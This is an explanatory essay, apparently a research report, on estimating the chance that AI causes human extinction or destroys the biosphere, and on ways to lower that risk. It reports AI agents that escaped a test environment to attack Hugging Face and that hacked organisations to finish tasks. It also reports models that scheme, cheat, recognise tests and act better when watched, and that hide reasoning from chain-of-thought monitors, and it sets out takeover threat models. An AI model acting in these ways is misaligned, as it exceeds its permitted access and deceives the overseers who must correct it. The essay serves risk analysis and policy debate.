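| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 2023 | AI turns out catastrophic, including through misuse | None given | 20% |
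| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | A catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization", including through misuse | None given | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | December 2024 | AI ends humanity | Thirty years | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Yann LeCun, then of Meta | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None given | Less than 0.01% |

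LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the work behind modern AI, thinks an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe people out. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, has put the risk from AI at zero.

Other sceptics decline to give a number. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be one that people can prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one popular route to extinction, an engineered virus. He compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole, and says that drug design would be very easy if this were not so.

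Xing's point is a good reason to doubt that an AI only slightly better than present ones could design a plague that works on the first try. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a system able to run thousands of experiments could design one. Khlaaf's objection is fair, but it also applies to the sceptics' numbers. LeCun's estimate of 0.01% is no easier to test than Hubinger's 10%, and it is much more precise.

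Hinton seems to accept most of Khlaaf's point. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

### Why the numbers can't be averaged

A mean of all these estimates would be misleading. For the institute's two camps, the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1.5%. Hardly anyone in either camp believed either number, and the data don't determine which kind of average to use.

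A more basic problem is that the estimates cover different outcomes. Amodei's figure would include a war fought with AI weapons that wrecked civilisation but left billions alive, while Hubinger's includes only the death of everyone. At the February meeting, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, but one AI safety leader there put extinction alone below 10%. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%, and the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. Either could reasonably be listed as his estimate in a table with one number per person.

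Time spans matter as much. If Hubinger's 10% per decade stayed constant, the risk would be 27% over Hinton's thirty years (1 − 0.9³) and about 54% by 2100. But the risk might not stay constant. If superintelligence arrived in 2035 and turned out to be aligned, most of the danger could be over, and the risk by 2100 might be barely higher than the risk by 2036. Converting an estimate from one span to another therefore requires an assumption about when the danger comes. News coverage can also confuse the spans. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate correctly in the article, but the summary at the top changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

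Some estimates also apply only under a condition. Comparing Williams's 70% with Hubinger's 10% requires knowing how likely Williams thinks it is that governments will regulate AI or companies will slow down together. Someone who thought either was very likely could consistently give both numbers.

The way people answer can matter even more than what they are asked. In one experiment, the institute gave members of the public examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median for human extinction fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts says that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and doubts that people who write 5% mean something so small. That seems right for most AI researchers, who are used to numbers. But the effect on the public was nearly a millionfold, so the format could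 still have a smaller effect on researchers' answers.

Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. The organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than average. The wording also differed slightly, and AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

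The estimates are also not independent. In June 2024, Hinton said that his own impression was a risk above 50%, but that he gave 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him. Averaging his lower figure with theirs counts their views twice. Language models are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered Grace and colleagues' question. The typical answer was about 10%. The models had learned from much the same writing, including a lot about these estimates, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

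People can judge weather and election forecasters by comparing their probabilities with how often the events happen. No one can do this for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check. No evidence settles whether superforecasters' skill at predicting events a year away carries over to 2100, or whether specialists' knowledge of AI matters more.

### The question nobody asked

No survey or tournament appears to have asked how likely AI is to destroy the biosphere. Saeri and colleagues came closest. Their experts gave "environmental harm" from AI more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 even with sensible precautions, but the severity scale measured things like human deaths and financial losses and, according to a footnote, did not directly include harm to animals. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 1.3% of answers named the environment as the main worry, and the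 example they print is about AI's carbon footprint.

The existing answers still give a rough upper limit. A misaligned AI that destroyed the biosphere would almost certainly kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently under its control. People should therefore think this outcome no more likely than extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI. That puts the limit at 5% for the median AI researcher in 2023 and 25% for the median safety leader in February 2026.

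Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates cover only human extinction, so they don't set an upper limit on the chance that AI destroys the biosphere. An AI might ruin the Earth while sheltering some people. The institute's catastrophe question doesn't set an upper limit either, because an AI that moved nearly everyone into shelters could ruin the Earth without killing a tenth of humanity.

An estimate for permanent disempowerment sets no lower limit on the probability that AI destroys the biosphere. A respondent could give 25% to permanent disempowerment and still think that any AI in control would leave the forests and seas alone.

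## Can the probability be worked out step by step?

A few researchers have split the question into smaller ones and calculated an answer from them. Anyone who disagrees can find the number they would change, which they can't do when a survey respondent answers "5%" without explaining it.

### Six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written while Carlsmith was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It gives the chance that certain AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

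| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
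| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build at only 40%. He reasoned that a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, even if its goals are imperfect, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. He also gave a 40% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a complete loss of human power. Such a disaster would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina but still fall far short of ending human control, and it might frighten governments into acting.

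He had little confidence in the precision of these numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about AI risk. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Some of the premises seem much more likely now than in 2021. Companies clearly have strong incentives to build AI agents, and few people would still give only a 65% chance that capable ones will be possible by 2070. But setting both premises to 100% raises the product only to 9.9%. The other premises concern how hard alignment is and how well people respond when it fails, and AI progress is much weaker evidence about those.

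### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They list four ways in which humanity could survive, and calculate the chance that all of them fail:

- **Technical plateau.** The science turns out to be too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful. Rapid recent progress counts against this.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. Every country and company would have to agree while each is tempted to carry on.
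- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. It need not be good, and an AI interested only in obscure mathematics might do. The trouble is that companies would respond to an AI that ignored people by building a more useful one.
- **Oversight.** Some AI systems would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

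They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, since a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. The table shows how likely five imaginary people think each way is to work if the ones above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
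| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's result is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ only ninefold on each line. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They argue that someone who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will save humanity must still allow a 20% chance that humanity will face extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will then work.

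These figures can't be compared with Carlsmith's without adjustment. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and a state in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. The figures also cover a few thousand years, which matters most for oversight because small risks add up. A 0.1% chance of failure each year comes to about 7% by 2100 but 63% over a thousand years.

### Comparable events

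In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the probability without premises about AI. Good forecasters often start with how frequently similar things have happened, then adjust from there. They call the similar things a *reference class*. Nothing is very similar to superhuman AI, so Freitas-Groff collected several classes that each resemble it in some way.

| Reference class | What the figures measure | Range | Weighted average |
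|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |
| AI systems existing in 2023 | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 0–59% | 2.3% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |

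The row on inventions gives a probability above zero, even though no invention has ever wiped out humanity, because Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical starting assumption. Under it, a run of *n* harmless inventions implies a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1) that the next one is fatal. Ten harmless inventions give 4.5%, and a hundred give 0.5%. The result therefore depends mostly on how many past inventions one considers threatening, which Freitas-Groff admits is subjective.

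Combining the classes in different ways gives a chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Freitas-Groff also estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources humans now have, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These higher figures do not measure the chance of losing control, because an obedient AI could manage a large share of the economy on people's behalf. Freitas-Groff expects the chance of an existential catastrophe to lie between the two sets of figures.

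The row on species is the closest any of these calculations comes to evidence about the rest of the living world. Humans have taken over much of the planet, and the average estimate is that they drive a modest share of other species extinct. But people need soil, crops and breathable air, so they have had some reason not to ruin everything. Machines would have less reason, so human history may lead us to underestimate the risk.

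Critics object that each side can choose the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff agrees that this happens but argues that the exercise still shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low probability. That seems right, and most of these classes don't support near-certain doom.

### Does multiplying distort the answer?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised Carlsmith's report but thought its estimate much too low, partly because of the method. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.5%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspected that the number of steps had produced it. Yudkowsky had earlier named this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In its best-known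 example, from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%.

The mistake is in the later steps. A candidate who has passed three stages he was expected to fail is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and his odds at the fourth should be much better than even. Similarly, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would suggest alignment was hard and governments were slow, and a complete takeover would then look more likely. Soares gave the premises in a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He got 69% for the six premises, so the number of steps matters much less to someone who is confident about each.

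Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. He called his estimate a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two for that. He also tried three premises instead of six and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. His better reply is that some claims do require several things to happen. Powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail to cope, and someone can sensibly doubt each of these for separate reasons. But he accepted part of the objection and was considering a higher probability that a disaster would grow into a total loss of power. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would double his result to about 10%.

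Soares also wanted survival broken into steps in the same way. If humanity needs at least twenty more years, an easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the danger seriously, and the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, its chance of surviving is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive without one of the three, which is a serious weakness in the argument. But the calculation still shows what Soares intended, that the choice of steps can easily decide the answer.

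The more recent *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accuses an optimistic blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy for splitting the argument into five stages. One stage is a roughly 70% chance that current training methods will keep the large majority of powerful systems aligned. A commenter argued that this number is reasonable if the best current methods work. The commenter has a point, because anyone who calls an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy still has to show which of its numbers is wrong.

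Cappelen and colleagues start from a list of ways to survive, but their estimate of the danger could be too low for the same reason as Carlsmith's. They multiply the chances that each of four ways fails, so even odds at every step give 1 in 16. The estimate would be too high if they had missed a way to survive, and they accept that their list may be incomplete. A fifth way that worked half the time would halve every figure in their bottom row.

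Cappelen and colleagues' framing may matter more than their arithmetic. They acknowledge that listing ways to survive puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk. A cautious reader who gives every item a low probability lowers the estimated risk when the items are Carlsmith's steps towards disaster, but raises it when they are Cappelen and colleagues' ways of surviving.

### Is there evidence for the inputs?

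Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the reasoning behind Carlsmith's numbers. Carlsmith relies on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but points out that the argument requires a far stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

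Ordinary misalignment is not enough to make an AI destroy the biosphere. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. Researchers have documented worse cases, such as a game-playing program that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests, but Thorstad notes many of these systems were very simple. Language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave the right moral reasons.

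A model's good answers in conversation now look like poor evidence that it will behave well under pressure. In the summer of 2026, models hacked other organisations when it helped them finish a task, even though they could have explained why this was wrong. But those agents had small and temporary aims, so the incidents don't establish Thorstad's strong claim.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power, and Thorstad examines the best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simple example, a program must choose one of four states to stay in for ever, one of which is being switched off. Nobody knows how much it values each state. If someone shuffled the values at random, being switched off would come out best only a quarter of the time, so most possible sets of values would lead the program to avoid it. The theorem extends this reasoning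 to networks of states, where choices that keep more options open are best for at least as many shufflings as choices that close them off.

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces "switched off" with Dreamland, a set of, say, a hundred connected states in which the program can only count sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting, the best state would be in Dreamland about 97% of the time (100 out of 103). If AI systems really chose this way, making them safe would be easy. If they didn't, because a sensible system would see a hundred ways of counting sheep as much the same thing, then we can't conclude from counting states that they would resist being switched off. Thorstad adds that training doesn't assign values at random, just as someone who helps an old lady across the street isn't merely lucky not to want to rob her, however many crimes were possible.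 Belrose and Pope made a similar objection to arguments that count possible goals.

Thorstad's case against the theorem is persuasive, but his strong claim goes further than Carlsmith's argument requires. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power on a large scale, and one successful system would be enough. If a hundred separately developed systems each had a 1% chance of seeking power on that scale, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%. Real systems are trained in similar ways, so they would probably either all have the flaw or all lack it, which would make the true figure lower.

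Thorstad's paper gives no probability. In an earlier review of Carlsmith's report, he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million, mainly because he gave only a 0.1% chance to safe systems being much harder to build and 0.5% to a disaster growing into a total loss of human power. The paper's arguments don't support numbers that low, because showing that an argument fails to establish its conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is false. A reader convinced by the paper still needs another source for a probability, such as reference classes, whose averages range from 0.03% to 4%, low but well above zero.

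### A calculation for the biosphere

None of these methods covers the biosphere as a whole. A rough estimate comes from multiplying the probabilities that superintelligence arrives, that it takes over if it arrives, and that it destroys the biosphere if it takes over.

The inputs below are illustrations, chosen to represent three kinds of opinion. Nobody has measured them.

| | Sceptical | Middle | Pessimistic |
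|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence this century | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Misaligned takeover, given that | 1% | 15% | 90% |
| Biosphere destroyed, given takeover | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| **Result** | **0.05%** | **3.6%** | **77%** |

The sceptical inputs imply a 0.5% chance of takeover, close to the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in 2022 for human extinction from AI. They also fit the views of people such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to keep AI under control, although those two give no number. The 10% input for destruction fits someone who thinks an AI would probably spare the Earth because doing so would require so little of it.

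The middle inputs imply a 12% chance of takeover, near Carlsmith's revised estimate and below the 20% Christiano gave in 2023. Their 30% for destruction is about what Greenblatt's figures suggest, assuming that an AI would only occasionally ruin the planet if it sheltered people. The pessimistic inputs are those of Soares and Yudkowsky, who expect an AI in control to use up the Earth. Soares's 77% for Carlsmith's premises matches the pessimistic result by coincidence, since it is his probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, whatever happens to other species. Counting only destruction completed by 2100 would require lowering the last input in every column, because some takeovers might happen too late for the destruction to be finished by then.

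The pessimistic result is about 1,540 times the sceptical one. The chance of takeover contributes a factor of 90, the chance of destruction a factor of 9, and the chance of superintelligence a factor of 1.9. The chance of takeover also matters most when each input in the middle column is varied across its whole range while the others are held fixed. It moves the result from 0.24% to 21.6%, compared with 1.2% to 10.8% for the chance of destruction and 2.3% to 4.3% for the chance of superintelligence. People who disagree about the fate of the biosphere therefore disagree mostly about alignment and control, and much less about when superintelligence will arrive.

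A reader who thinks each column is equally likely to be right should average the three results, which gives 27%. Averaging each input first gives 75%, 35% and 43%, which multiply to only 11%. The lower figure is wrong because, as Soares objects, it ignores the evidence a takeover would give about which column is right. If misaligned AI had taken over, there would be an 87% chance that the pessimists were right, which would raise the chance of destruction to 82%, nearly twice the 43% used in the multiplication.

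It also means that even a little belief in the pessimistic column adds a lot to the overall probability. A reader who gives that column a 5% chance of being right gets 3.8% from it alone, which is more than the middle column's result.

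## What could lower the risk without a ban?

Most proposals short of a ban would work by lowering the chance of a misaligned takeover, and they would protect other species mainly by keeping people in charge. Halving that chance would cut the middle estimate of the risk to the biosphere from 3.6% to 1.8%.

### Alignment research

Alignment researchers try to give an AI the intended goals and to check whether it has them. Checking is probably harder, since good behaviour from a weak system proves little about its goals. Success would mean having good grounds to predict that a system able to overpower people wouldn't try to, even when it believed nobody was watching.

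Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might lower the risk by revealing a model's hidden aims. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, and the team that could only send it questions failed. This result is encouraging, but the experimenters could check the teams' answers because they had planted the aim themselves. With a superintelligence, nobody could check whether the teams had found everything.

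Developers also read a model's *chain of thought*, the notes it writes while working on a problem. This works only if the notes reflect the model's real reasoning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He also says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its notes when told to. He still thinks AI monitors could catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if developers improved the monitors as the models improved.

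Results from Anthropic's automated misalignment tests are encouraging. Scores, where lower is better, fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that the models are also getting better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they know they are being tested.

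Developers don't claim to have a settled plan for superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that work on alignment and monitoring will probably not advance fast enough for AI to improve as quickly as it otherwise could. He expects the main current ways of checking alignment to work less well as models improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Present methods rely on people being able to judge a model's work and on the model not noticing when they check it, and both conditions become less certain as models become more capable.

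Alignment research could lower the chance of an AI takeover and, even if it only partly succeeded, might also lower the chance that a takeover would destroy the biosphere. Greenblatt's estimates depend heavily on whether an AI in control would care even slightly about people, and one that cared slightly about what people want might leave the Earth alone.

### Testing and licensing

A government could bar a company from going ahead with a model until the model had passed certain tests. In early December 2026 the US Congress had three serious proposals of this kind, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

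| Proposal | Sponsors | How the government could stop a model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Block a model it finds dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Refuse the approval a company needs before release | Harm can happen before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Block a model, or require limits on how fast capabilities grow, with government evaluators inside companies | Most measures take 18 months to start |

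The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, shows how hard it is to define when the government may intervene. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies would also have to publish information about their largest models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside reviewers, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. These duties would help a regulator notice trouble, but if it had to show imminent danger before acting, it might be too late to stop a system that had behaved safely while waiting for a chance to cause harm.

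Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need the regulator's approval to release an advanced model, so the regulator would not have to prove danger first. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Act would not cover what happens inside a company before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, so a release licence would not have prevented the attack.

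OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar criticism, saying that the industry's older safety policies concentrated on finished models. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes "safety cases", explicit arguments that a step is safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman welcomed a federal framework but did not want companies to wait for one.

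The SAFE AI Act comes closest to closing this gap, since its evaluators would already be inside the companies, but it would be slow to start. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did at the old pace. The draft would also make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties. This would give developers a good incentive to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack, but a poor one to prevent a takeover, because no courts would remain to enforce the liability.

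Regulation depends on good tests, and there is still no settled way to measure whether a system would try to escape human control. Testing for dangerous abilities is easier, so regulators would probably do better to stop models that could win a conflict with humans than to look for the ones that would try to. Limiting capability in this way might delay superintelligence as well as make takeover less likely.

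### Slowing down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). The signatories want governments to help build the technical and institutional means of keeping future AI under meaningful human oversight, but they don't ask for a halt, according to a post on the Criminal Law Library Blog.

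In September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could cause catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

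He proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. Trump did not, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

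Amodei thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Today's models scheme and cheat, so researchers can study those behaviors, and he believes an extra year or two for this work could greatly reduce the risk.

All of that benefit would have to come from a lower chance of takeover, because a two-year delay hardly changes the chance that superintelligence arrives this century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates, the chance that AGI has arrived rises by only about 0.6 percentage points a year between 2065 and 2100, so a two-year delay would reduce the chance of AGI by 2100 by about one point.

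In November, Anthropic said it would postpone pretraining its next model, the stage in which a network learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a wait slows the intelligence explosion directly. If a company trained a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research for a thirteenth of the time, and a 90-day wait for half of it. A fixed wait also matters more as new generations come faster, because a 90-day wait would limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to about four a year.

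Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company decides which research counts as capabilities work, which must wait, and which counts as safety work, which need not. Evaluators inside the company could answer much of this criticism if they were free to publish what they found.

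A common objection to slowing American AI development is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese companies train on American models' outputs and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it. This seems to answer the objection well for a slowdown of some months, but less well for one of several years, which would outlast even a 14-month lead.

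### Choosing a speed limit

Companies that agree to slow down need a common way to measure their progress. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on AI's capability relative to people, with adequate safeguards required before AI passes each one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue there that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control, so they want limits whether or not alignment succeeds.

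Pachocki suggests using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word or part of a word, the model gives a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. The measure, also called pretraining loss, is

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures it mainly on its own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the right continuation a probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached 0.91, or 40%. A model at 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability passes 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

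He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. He prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because models outgrow benchmarks within a few years, while researchers have tracked perplexity from the earliest language models to the latest.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in reply and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three faults with this one. Loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家 gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, along with Anthropic's score for their general ability:

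| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that a company could avoid the limit at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. If only pretraining were limited, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

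Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes the same criticisms but still finds perplexity highly useful. Kaplan would keep it and also measure the finished model's ability, how well the model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That combination looks harder to cheat, although its benchmarks would need to be replaced regularly.

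Even with better measurement, developers would not know where to set the limit. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Developers would have to set the limit below the first system that could win a conflict with people, without knowing how capable that system would be, and a cautious limit might forbid much that is harmless.

### Threatening each other's projects

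States might hold one another back without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state raced for a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then corrupt training runs or attack power supplies with computer viruses, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A government that expected this would have little reason to start. To limit any conflict, the three want states to make clear in advance what would provoke which response, and to build data centres far from cities.

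Unlike alignment research, deterrence would mainly lower the chance that anyone builds superintelligence, or at least delay it. It doesn't require a treaty or trust between states, and states already spy on and hack one another.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A breakthrough in training methods is harder to see than a missile launch. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a rival watching only for larger training runs could miss a lot of progress. A state that struck early would look like the aggressor, but if it waited until AI was improving itself quickly, it might have only weeks left to act. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate, whereas here a state would have to strike first, possibly against a nuclear power.

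Sabotage may also only delay AI development. The Stuxnet computer worm set back Iran's uranium enrichment programme around 2010 by wrecking centrifuges, but did not end it. A government deterred from seeking dominance might still let its companies build dangerous systems by accident, since the threat of sabotage is aimed more at rivals' ambitions than at the AI's goals. Deterrence seems more useful for making states cautious than for preventing superintelligence for decades.

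### Does slowing down only postpone the danger?

Like other advocates of a ban, Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues that slowing down does not remove the danger, because companies would still be heading for superintelligence. If nobody can control one when they build it, the delay will have postponed the outcome without changing it.

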